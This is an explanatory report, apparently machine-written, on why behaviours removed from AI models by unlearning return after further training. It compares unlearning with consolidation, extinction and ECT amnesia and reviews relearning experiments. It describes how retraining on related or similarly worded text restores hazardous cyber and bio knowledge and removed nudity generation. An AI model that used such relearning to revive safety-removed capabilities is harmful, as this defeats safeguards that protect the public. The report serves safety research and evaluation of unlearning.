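# Why removed behaviours return after machine unlearning: a comparison with memory consolidation, reconsolidation and ECT amnesia

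## What unlearning, consolidation and amnesia are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Developers want this because privacy law in Europe and California gives people rights to have their data deleted, publishers object to models that can recite their books, and some technical knowledge could help a user mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

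The removed material often comes back after a little more training. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on four-option questions about cyberattack techniques. The model scored 57.6% before unlearning and 23.9% after, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the material and tested it on the remaining fifth. The score rose to 57.1%.

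The test was small, with 203 questions, about forty of them in the fifth held back from retraining, and the 57.1% is the best (smoothed) score over 100 passes through the retraining data. But a different unlearning method, applied to the dates of twentieth-century events, gave similar results, with scores of 68.4% before unlearning, 33.0% after it and 64.3% after retraining. The design comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) and is called a held-out recovery test below. A model unlearns a set of facts, is retrained on some of them, and is then tested on the rest. The facts have to be independent of one another. Knowing the year of one event helps little with the year of another, so the retraining could hardly have taught the model the missing answers afresh, and some information about them had survived the unlearning.

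One proposed explanation draws on research on memory in people and animals, where responses that seem lost also return. Evaluating it requires some terms from both fields.

### How a network learns

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers in that chain that training can change, and Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns low probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

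$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

Pretraining does this on a very large, general collection of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Most unlearning methods for language models are a form of fine-tuning, which is why they take little compute.

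A network trained by gradient descent generally has a distributed representation, in which each fact is spread over many weights and each weight helps store many facts. An engineer therefore cannot simply look up the weights that hold one fact and set them to zero.

Each layer of the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Across many inputs, these representations vary a great deal along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along most of the others, called the minor components.

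### What counts as having unlearned

The usual standard is a comparison with a model that never saw the data. The forget set holds the examples whose effect should go, and the retain set holds those whose effect should stay. A developer could always train again from the beginning on the retain set alone. That is too expensive for a large model, so an unlearning method starts from the existing weights and tries to arrive at the same place. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the formal version. Let $A(D)$ be the result of training on the data $D$, let $S$ be the forget set, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

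$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, even by inspecting the weights.

Meeting this standard can require little change to the model. Suppose the forget set contains an ordinary photograph of a cat. A model retrained without it would still recognise the cat, because thousands of other cat pictures remain in the training data, so a perfect method should leave the model almost unchanged. If the photograph had been mislabelled "chair", only a model trained on it would repeat the mistake, so the method would have to change how the model classifies the photograph.

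Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal untraining, which means removing the influence of particular examples. They want to reserve the word unlearning for a more ambitious goal, in which the forget set is only a sample of some concept or behaviour and all of that concept or behaviour must be removed. The comparison model is then $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour, including those missing from the forget set. A request to delete one person's records calls for untraining, while removing a model's ability to help with weapons calls for unlearning in this strict sense. The difference matters in practice. In experiments they cite on corrupted data, methods built for untraining failed badly when the experimenters had found only some of the corrupted examples.

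Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both goals, and this report does too. Much of the work on returning behaviour concerns the more ambitious goal, for which a retrained model usually doesn't exist. Nobody has a second Llama trained on the same data without the material on hacking, for example. Researchers instead aim for chance accuracy, which is a rough substitute because a model with no such training might still beat 25% by general reasoning. TOFU, a widely used test, avoids this problem by using biographies of 200 invented authors. The model learns them in fine-tuning, so it is practical to train a comparison model without some of them.

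### Three methods

The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta(x)$ to a text $x$, and $D_f$ is the forget set. Each method lowers its loss by gradient descent, usually with an added term that rewards unchanged performance on the retain set.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training makes the forget-set text more probable, and this method makes it less probable by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

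Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to make models forget particular passages with only a few updates. However, the loss has no lower bound, and its gradient on an example does not shrink once the model has stopped producing that example, so a long training run can reduce the model's output to gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) was the method behind the cyberattack result above. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it to stop that collapse, by measuring how far the probability has fallen from its value $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ in the original model:

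$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, so examples that the model has already stopped producing have less effect on each update.

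Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the internal representations. If $h(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ at a chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a scaling constant, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big].$$

It pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards a meaningless point, while the retain term keeps those of harmless text near their old values. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach. In the paper's first version, the direction of the push came from the contrast between prompts about a novice and prompts about an expert. The cyberattack questions also come from its benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

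None of these losses measures whether the information has left the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO reward any fall in output probability, whatever its cause, and RMU rewards a displaced representation. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's changes to the weights are not interpretable, so researchers have to test whether the information remains, because they can't tell by inspecting the weights.

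One test is to train the model again. If this brings back some of the removed content, it is called relearning, and it is called benign relearning when the new training data do not contain that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which data on a related topic, or only in a similar sentence format, were enough to bring it back.

### Consolidation, extinction and amnesia

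In memory research, an engram is the set of cells and connections that physically hold a memory. A new engram is fragile. Consolidation refers to two processes that make it more resistant to disruption, on very different timescales.

Synaptic consolidation takes hours. Learning changes the strength of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and the cells must then make new proteins for the change to last. A drug or injury that interferes during those hours can prevent a lasting memory from forming, but the same interference a day later typically has much less effect.

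In systems consolidation, which takes weeks to years, many memories come to depend less on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and more on networks spread across the cortex. Researchers disagree about whether detailed memories of personal events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

Reconsolidation is a proposed further stage in which recalling a settled memory can make it vulnerable again for some hours, until the brain restabilises it. Interference during that time could weaken an old memory that would otherwise have withstood it.

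Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its expected outcome stops occurring. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes a shock freezes at the tone; after enough tones without shocks, it freezes less. The response can reappear after a delay with no further training, which is called spontaneous recovery, or when the animal hears the tone somewhere else. The common view is therefore that extinction largely adds new learning that suppresses the old response, rather than erasing the old learning.

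Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before an injury or treatment. It often affects recent memories more than old ones, a pattern called a temporal gradient. An obvious explanation is that the older memories had already had time to consolidate.

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is a treatment mainly for severe depression. Doctors pass a brief electric current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to trigger a short seizure, and they repeat this over several weeks. Some patients lose memories from before the treatment, especially from the last few months. Electroconvulsive shock (ECS) is the counterpart in animal experiments, where researchers can choose exactly how long after learning to trigger the seizure.

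Extinction and ECT would make different models for unlearning. Extinction trains an animal against a particular response, much as gradient ascent trains a model against particular text. An ECT seizure disrupts the brain broadly, with no equivalent of a forget set, and which memories it impairs depends partly on their age.

### Storage loss and access loss

A person who cannot recall a name may have lost it, or may recall it a minute later when given the first letter. In storage loss the memory trace is gone, while in access loss the trace remains but the usual cue no longer reaches it. Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, find versions of this old distinction in several fields. Philosophers separate permanent loss from temporary inaccessibility, psychologists separate how strongly a memory is stored from how easily it can be retrieved, and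 some neuroscientists describe forgetting as a change in how accessible engram cells are.

Deeb and Roger give storage loss a precise meaning for neural networks. If a model has lost the information about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, for example, its weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from the randomness of training, as those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ must be zero: $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, and nobody can check directly whether a large model meets it.

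Access loss is easier to demonstrate than storage loss, because one successful cue is enough to show that the material is still stored. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned material in English passed the TOFU forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Storage loss can't be shown as decisively, because however many cues fail, another might have worked.

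Psychologists also treat savings as a sign that a memory trace survives. Savings occur when someone relearns a thing faster than they first learned it, even if they remembered none of it at the start. This measure is hard to apply to language models. Deeb and Roger object that a count of relearning steps means little without a reliable baseline. The natural baseline is the speed of first learning, but that happened during a pretraining run that is too expensive to repeat. Their held-out test needs a simpler control, a model that never learned either part of the set. Training that model on one part should not improve its performance on the other.

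### The hypothesis as three claims

The explanation drawn from memory science depends on a difference in speed. Under the same training, some parts of a learning system change quickly (fast components) and others slowly (slow components). The hypothesis then makes three claims about unlearning:

1. Removal mostly changes a fast component.
2. A slower, more distributed component keeps the original knowledge or behaviour.
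3. The behaviour returns when further training undoes the fast change, or when that change fades.

They can fail separately. For example, a trace might survive even though the behaviour returns by a route that doesn't undo the removal.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, report the kind of evidence that would support claim 1. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for far longer. However, this was ordinary fine-tuning on narrower data, not an unlearning method. Claim 1 would be hard to defend if, under methods such as NPO or RMU, the representations that support a behaviour broke down as early as the behaviour itself, or if these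 methods mainly changed directions that are slow to move.

Claim 2 is that a trace of the removed behaviour survives unlearning, and that this trace is slow to change and widely distributed. It would count against survival if the unlearned model did no better than the control on a held-out recovery test, showed no savings, and did not recover the behaviour with any other cue. A good recovery score, however, would not show that the trace is slow to change or widely distributed. That part of the claim would be wrong if the trace were confined to a few weights, or if further training removed it as quickly as unlearning had removed the behaviour.

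"Distributed" also differs from "shared". In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts and found that its recall of certain old ones collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although the old facts never reappeared in training. They trace the collapse to a quick, reversible shift of all the old representations in one common direction, and the lasting decline to small changes specific to each fact. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that unlearning mostly alters the dominant components, which are shared by many inputs, and that relearning readily restores them.

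Claim 3 is about cause, so an intervention is the best way to test it. The claim is wrong if subtracting the fast change from an unlearned model does not bring the behaviour back, or if the behaviour returns while the fast change is still fully in place. In either case, relearning has built a new route to the old answers. The word "fades" also needs qualifying, because an animal's brain keeps changing between tests while a stored model's weights do not. The closest equivalent to spontaneous recovery in a network is therefore a return of the behaviour during further training on something else.

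## What comes back when an unlearned model is trained again

### Savings and the control they need

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to detect memories that a person can no longer recall. He was his own only subject. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), describes how he memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight rows at a sitting, until he could recite each row twice without a mistake. He left them alone for between twenty minutes and 31 days, then learned them again to the same standard. Savings are the share of the original learning time that he did not need the second time:

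$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the time Ebbinghaus first took to learn the rows and $L_t$ is the time he took to relearn them after a delay $t$. In an example from Murre and Dros (2015), *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later has saved 5 out of 25, or 20%. After 31 days Ebbinghaus still saved about a fifth of the original work. Murre and Dros repeated his experiment with one subject and 70 hours of learning, and obtained a similar forgetting curve.

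Savings in relearning time can reveal a trace that a recall test misses. Someone who fails to recite a list may have lost it completely or may retain too little of it to recite. If nothing remained from the first learning, relearning the list should take as long as learning a new one, so when it takes less time, something must have survived.

The argument depends on knowing how long an unfamiliar list would take to learn. The time of first learning only approximates this, because practice at memorising nonsense makes any later list faster to learn. Ebbinghaus practised extensively beforehand to limit this problem, and one of his other experiments avoided it. He went through sets of six 16-syllable lists a fixed number of times and learned them fully the next day. Murre and Chessa (2022) report in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that sets he had never seen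 took 1,270 seconds on average, while sets he had repeated 64 times the day before took 454. Even eight repetitions, roughly a quarter of what he needed to learn a set, reduced the time to 1,167 seconds.

For a language model, the equivalent of the unseen list is a control model that was never taught the material. Without this control, a higher score after retraining might only mean that the retraining taught the model the answers or how to handle the test format.

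Counting retraining steps, the most direct copy of Ebbinghaus's method, has other problems besides the missing baseline. Deeb and Roger point out that some unlearning methods deliberately slow fine-tuning, so a model could relearn slowly even with all its knowledge intact. The size of the savings is also hard to interpret because, as Murre and Chessa note, savings are comparable only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus's learning came close to that, but a network's progress under gradient descent is usually very uneven, so a model that relearns in half the steps has not necessarily kept half of what it knew.

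### The held-out recovery test

Deeb and Roger faced the same problem as Ebbinghaus, though they do not refer to him, and dealt with it by choosing retraining data that could not teach the answers. They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They then compared its score with that of the original model after the same retraining. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the results were less likely to depend on one particular wording.

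The fifth part can come back because unlearning may have taught the model a general tendency to withhold such facts. Retraining on the other four parts would then weaken that tendency. The "free-lunch" theorem about distributed storage describes a more basic reason why training on part of a set can restore the rest.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of the WMDP hazardous-knowledge questions without overlapping items. They considered only models whose score on the retain set fell by at most 5%. On all this material, which the model had learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Two years later,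 Xiao and colleagues' cyberattack result, with NPO, was even closer to full recovery.

The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies with no correction for guessing, so a model that only guessed would still score above zero. If the original model answered 70% of four-option questions correctly, guessing would give a ratio of 36%, which is far below 88%. Weak unlearning does not explain the recovery either. When the experimenters applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates.

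The never-taught control used a fourth set of facts, random birth years for invented people. After retraining on four of the five parts of this set, a model that had never seen any of the facts scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody can run the same control for pretraining facts, so the argument there depends on the facts being independent of each other. This is less certain for exam questions than for dates, because practice in one subject might help a little in another.

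The invented birth years were also the one clear exception to the pattern. The model had learned them in an extra round of fine-tuning. They largely returned after RMU, but the recovery rate after the other two methods was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

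The experimenters also checked whether the test can find knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the birth years while changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birth years by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, so that only the chosen birth years would be hidden. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on part of that set quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

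The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method suppressed each fact in a different place in the network, retraining on four parts of the facts would bring back only the facts in those four.

### Return after training on other material

In a held-out test, the retraining data come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining on less of the unlearned information could still restore it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, unlearned that material, and retrained the model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the original model answered Hermione Granger, the unlearned model answered Emily, and the retrained model answered Hermione Granger again. After light unlearning, the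 name returned in more than 70% of cases, but it was harder to recover after further unlearning.

They also had a model memorise an excerpt from one of the novels and then used gradient ascent to remove it. Retraining the model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt, made it reproduce parts of the excerpt word for word. Similarly, the quality of a model's answers about hazardous biology fell from 5.92 to 1 on a ten-point scale after NPO, then rose to 5.08 after retraining on general background text that did not answer the test questions.

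A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues shows more clearly that retraining can revive an unlearned association. They had a model memorise lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the retraining data. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of test prompts after 17 retraining steps. The rate was 97% with five repetitions, 23% with three and zero with one. The case with one repetition is much like a control in which the model was never taught the pair. The retraining was the same but there was hardly any association to revive, so the retraining alone did not teach the model to write "Mark".

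In this experiment, unlearning made both names less probable but left the link between them intact. Once training had restored the first name, the second became more probable again too.

### Shared topic or shared form

Different retraining data bring back different amounts, and researchers disagree about why. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, a benchmark from largely the same group, compared three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the closest text was about Harry himself, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the last was Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin filler that designers use. They measured recovery with ROUGE-L, the proportion of a reference answer that reappears, in the same order, in the model's answer. The reference was the original model's own answer. After unlearning with NPO, the scores were:

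| Unlearned material | Before retraining | Close topic | More distant topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| Famous people | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery tends to increase with relevance. The first two rows fit that conclusion well, but the third does not, because the distant topic (car brands) led to slightly more recovery than the close one (films and celebrities). Filler lowered the score for famous people under all three unlearning methods compared.

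ROUGE-L also rewards ordinary phrasing, so a model can score well above zero on facts it was never taught. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a control model on TOFU without the authors in the forget set. On questions about those authors it scored 0.381, against 0.908 for the model trained on them. When asked which of one author's books reflects his father's work as a radiologist, it repeated the wording of the question and made up a title. The unlearned models in the hazardous-knowledge row above often produced broken text, so some of the rise after retraining, especially on filler, may be a return of fluent English rather than biology.

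In February 2026, Sangyeon Yoon and colleagues rejected shared topic as the main cause of recovery in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They noted that the BLUR comparison made one full pass through each set of retraining texts, so larger sets produced more updates to the weights. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. They reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every set within a benchmark (30 for Harry Potter, 9 for hazardous knowledge and 4 for famous people) and took the best score at any step. Most of the close topic's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other texts.

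Their own explanation is that recovery depends on similar sentence form. To test it they used TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each invented author. Starting from a Llama-2 model that had learned all of them, they unlearned ten authors and then tried to bring back those authors' full names. A typical test question gives a birthplace and a date of birth and asks for the full name of the author. They compared two retraining sets:

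- The topic set held the other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born.
- The form set held questions that also asked for a full name, but about authors whom the model had not unlearned.

They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits, $d$, needed to turn one sentence $s_1$ into another, $s_2$, and dividing by the length of the longer one:

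$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

The form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the topic set 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the topic set brought back none of the names, however long it continued. The form set brought names back within a few updates. It also did better than the topic set after NPO and SCRUB, which trains the model away from its original answers on the forget set. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, and the form set restored them completely.

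The failure of the topic set is surprising because it contained the missing names. One of its answers gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the test is to name the author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. The topic set is also the remainder of the forget set, so that half of the experiment is close to a held-out recovery test. The other half shows that the names were still in the weights, but someone who had run only the topic-set half might have concluded that gradient ascent had erased them. The weak recovery of invented birth years in Deeb and Roger's experiment may therefore not mean that the years were erased, since a different retraining set might have restored them.

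Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the suppression of wording that the answers share. They split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and keywords (the name itself), and tracked the loss on each. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the keywords, because the template occurs in every answer of this kind and the updates from many examples added up on it. Retraining on other authors' names restored the template, and the unlearned names came back with it. Consistent with this, the gradient from the form set pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the test questions, while the gradient from the topic set was less closely aligned.

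One weakness of the comparison is that the two sets differ in more than form, since the model had just unlearned the examples in the topic set but not those in the form set. Form also does little to explain the BLUR results, because the retraining texts all had similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.23. The earlier experiment with "Anthony" gives the form explanation some support. When Hu and colleagues retrained that model on Japanese text ending in "Anthony", the pair returned in 9% of prompts, no more than with gibberish. It returned in 20% after retraining on a list of English women's names, which looked like the original lists but did not include "Anthony", and in 100% after retraining on English text ending in "Anthony".

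The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose provides better evidence for the role of form, because it changes the wording of the forget set but not the facts. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o reword the name questions in many ways, which reduced their average similarity to the form set from 0.45 to 0.22. Because the questions no longer shared a template, gradient ascent acted about equally on template and keywords. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the form set no longer brought back any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which spared some of its other knowledge. Its ROUGE score on the retain set was 0.41, against 0.10 with the original wording.

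That is still heavy damage, given that Lu and colleagues measured about 0.90 on the retained part of TOFU in a similar Llama-2 model before any unlearning. The rewording also defeats the retraining set that exploited the old template, but other sets might still work, as the contrast between the topic set and the form set showed.

### An image model with borrowed terms

Most of the work on language models mentions memory only as a figure of speech. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws more on psychology, citing the classic division between short-term and long-term memory and the effects of damage to the hippocampus. For text-to-image models, it distinguishes short-term forgetting, in which a removed concept returns after a little retraining, from long-term forgetting, in which it returns slowly or hardly at all.

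Their procedure starts from a few images of the removed concept. They run the image generator backwards to find the internal codes that would produce those images, then blend the codes to make more training examples. They then train a LoRA adapter, which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They applied this to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had removed the ability to depict nudity, and tested them with prompts that all led the original model to produce nude images.

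The unlearning methods differed widely in how well they withstood retraining. After unlearning with ESD, 20% of such prompts still worked, and retraining raised that share to 68%. With MACE, retraining raised it only from 9% to 25%. With SHS, no prompts worked before or after retraining, but SHS had badly damaged the model in general. Its score on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, was 129 on ordinary prompts, against 17 for the original model. SHS may therefore have resisted retraining because the generator no longer worked properly. MACE had an FID score of 18, so such damage cannot explain its resistance.

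The memory terms fit these results loosely. In psychology, short-term memory is a store that holds a little information for a short time. Polowczyk and colleagues use "short-term forgetting" for nearly the opposite situation, in which the concept remains in something they liken to long-term memory and the model temporarily loses access to it. Their two categories describe how easily a concept returns, not two separate stores. They hypothesize that easily reversed unlearning masks a concept and that lasting unlearning moves its representation elsewhere.

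The experiment also lacks the main strength of the held-out test, because the retraining images show the concept that the model is supposed to recover. Engineers routinely use LoRA to teach image models new concepts from a few pictures, so quick learning does not by itself show that a trace survived. Running the same retraining on a model that never had the concept would settle the question. The large gap between ESD and MACE does suggest that the methods leave different amounts of the concept behind, or leave it easier or harder to reach.

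### Speed and location

How quickly a removed behaviour returns also depends on the retraining method. Yoon and colleagues found that retraining an unlearned model with LoRA restored the names faster than training all the weights. Any trace left in the model was the same in both cases, so the difference in speed came entirely from the retraining method. Hu and colleagues found that retraining a model unlearned with RMU worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had disturbed. This suggests where the obstacle is, but the knowledge it blocks may be somewhere else. They also found that the same kind of model easily recovered its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the topic.

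Only one of these experiments started with knowledge in a known location. Deeb and Roger had confined the birth years to the first half of the layers, and the held-back facts returned quickly. Dates from pretraining, which could be anywhere in the network, returned just as readily. Fast return therefore supports only the part of claim 2 that says a trace survives. Researchers have to examine the weights and representations to find out whether the trace is distributed, or whether it is slower to change than whatever suppressed it.

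Ebbinghaus was in the same position. He described three theories of forgetting current in his day: newer images cover older ones, ideas sink and leave only a disposition to return, or memories crumble into parts. He adopted savings partly because he could measure them without choosing between these theories, but this also meant he could not use his results to determine which was right.

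## Why relearning part of a memory can restore the rest

In a held-out recovery test, retraining on four-fifths of a set of facts can bring back the remaining fifth. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed this effect in a small neural network in 1986, and Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that it is the expected result in a simple class of networks. In their procedure, a network learns two intermixed sets of associations, A1 and A2, and then partly forgets both. The experimenter tests A1, retrains the network only on A2, and tests A1 again. If the error on A1 has fallen, free-lunch learning has occurred, so called because the network had no further training on A1.

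Deeb and Roger do not cite this research, but their test has the same design, with unlearning in place of forgetting. The mathematics of free-lunch learning therefore applies to it to the extent that a language model resembles the networks in the proof.

### Evidence from people

In 2001 Stone, Hunkin and Hornby taught people the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, and their memory for the others improved too. The improvement was smaller in a control condition that was comparable to learning a new set of associations.

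Other experiments suggest the opposite. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, compared two kinds of computer models of memory. Models that adjust to reduce the error on a whole set of items predict that relearning part of the set helps the rest, while models that add each item to memory separately predict that it harms the rest. A new study in the same paper broadly supported the second prediction. Psychologists have also long known that people who see some of the words from a list they have learned often recall fewer of the others. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, suggest that the findings conflict because the experiments use such varied materials and procedures.

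Experiments on partial restudy differ in how long people wait before restudying. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information* (Trißl and Bäuml, 2022), students studied 15 unrelated nouns, and some restudied ten of them ten minutes later. Immediately after restudy, these students recalled 65.8% of the other five words, compared with 51.7% for students who had restudied none. When the delay was 30 minutes, the figures were 64.2% and 46.7%. The students who restudied then forgot the other words at about the original rate, starting from the higher level. Earlier experiments in which people restudied within a minute had found no benefit for the other words.

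This fits the 2007 proof's prediction that recovery should grow with the amount forgotten, because people forget little in a minute. Trißl and Bäuml instead propose that restudying a word revives the mental context in which the person first saw the list, and that this context then cues the remaining words. That would repair a loss of access, and it could happen even if the brain stored every word in a separate place. The human experiments therefore show that partial relearning sometimes restores the rest, but not that distributed storage is the reason.

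### The linear case

The reason is clearer for networks. The network in the proof has a single layer of weights $w$ and one output, the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the numbers in the input $x$. Let $w_0$ be weights that give the right answer for every item in A1 and A2. Forgetting changes them to $w_0 + v$, where $v$ is the forgetting vector. The output for an item with input $x$ is then wrong by $x \cdot v$. If the rows of the matrix $X_1$ are the inputs of A1, the total squared error on A1 is $\lVert X_1 v \rVert^2$.

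Now the network relearns A2 by gradient descent. Every update adds some multiple of the inputs in A2 to the weights, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. Training stops when the error on A2 reaches zero, and by then it has removed exactly the part of $v$ that lies in those directions. If $P_2$ is the projection onto them, that part is $P_2 v$, and the error on A1 changes as follows:

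$$\lVert X_1 v \rVert^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \lVert X_1 (I - P_2)\, v \rVert^2$$

A simple example is a network with two weights and one item in each set, with inputs $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.71, 0.71)$. If forgetting shifts the weights by $v = (1, 0.5)$, the squared error on the first item is $1^2 = 1$. Relearning the second item removes $P_2 v = (0.75, 0.75)$ from this shift and leaves $(0.25, -0.25)$. The error on the first item then falls to $0.25^2$, or about 0.06, even though the network was not retrained on that item.

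Relearning one item can also make the other worse. If $v = (0, 1)$, the network still produces the first item without error after forgetting. Relearning the second leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which raises the error on the first from 0 to 0.25. The weights are now closer to $w_0$ than before, at a distance of 0.71 instead of 1, but the remaining displacement now affects the first item. Across random pairs of inputs and random directions of forgetting, relearning one item improves the other 68% of the time in a network of this size.

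The average size of the benefit follows from the same formula. When the inputs in A1 point in random directions, the expected error is proportional to the squared length of whatever remains of $v$. Relearning $n_2$ items removes the part of $v$ that lies in $n_2$ of the $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of weights. If $v$ is random as well, that part holds on average $n_2/n$ of its squared length, so

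$$\text{expected fraction recovered} = \frac{n_2}{n}.$$

A network with 100 weights that relearns 50 of 100 items should recover half of what it lost on the other 50. In 1,000 simulations, Stone and Jupp found an average recovery of about half, with most runs close to that. The result requires at least as many weights as items, but weights beyond that number reduce the benefit. Relearning 90 of 100 items recovers 90% of the loss on the other 10 in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000. Stone and Jupp therefore suggest that the brain may benefit from pruning inactive synapses.

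All the weights in this network learn at the same rate. The old memory returns because $w_0$ is still present beneath $v$, and relearning removes some of $v$. A held-out recovery test can therefore succeed without separate fast and slow components, so its success is not evidence that a network has them.

### Recovery and generalisation

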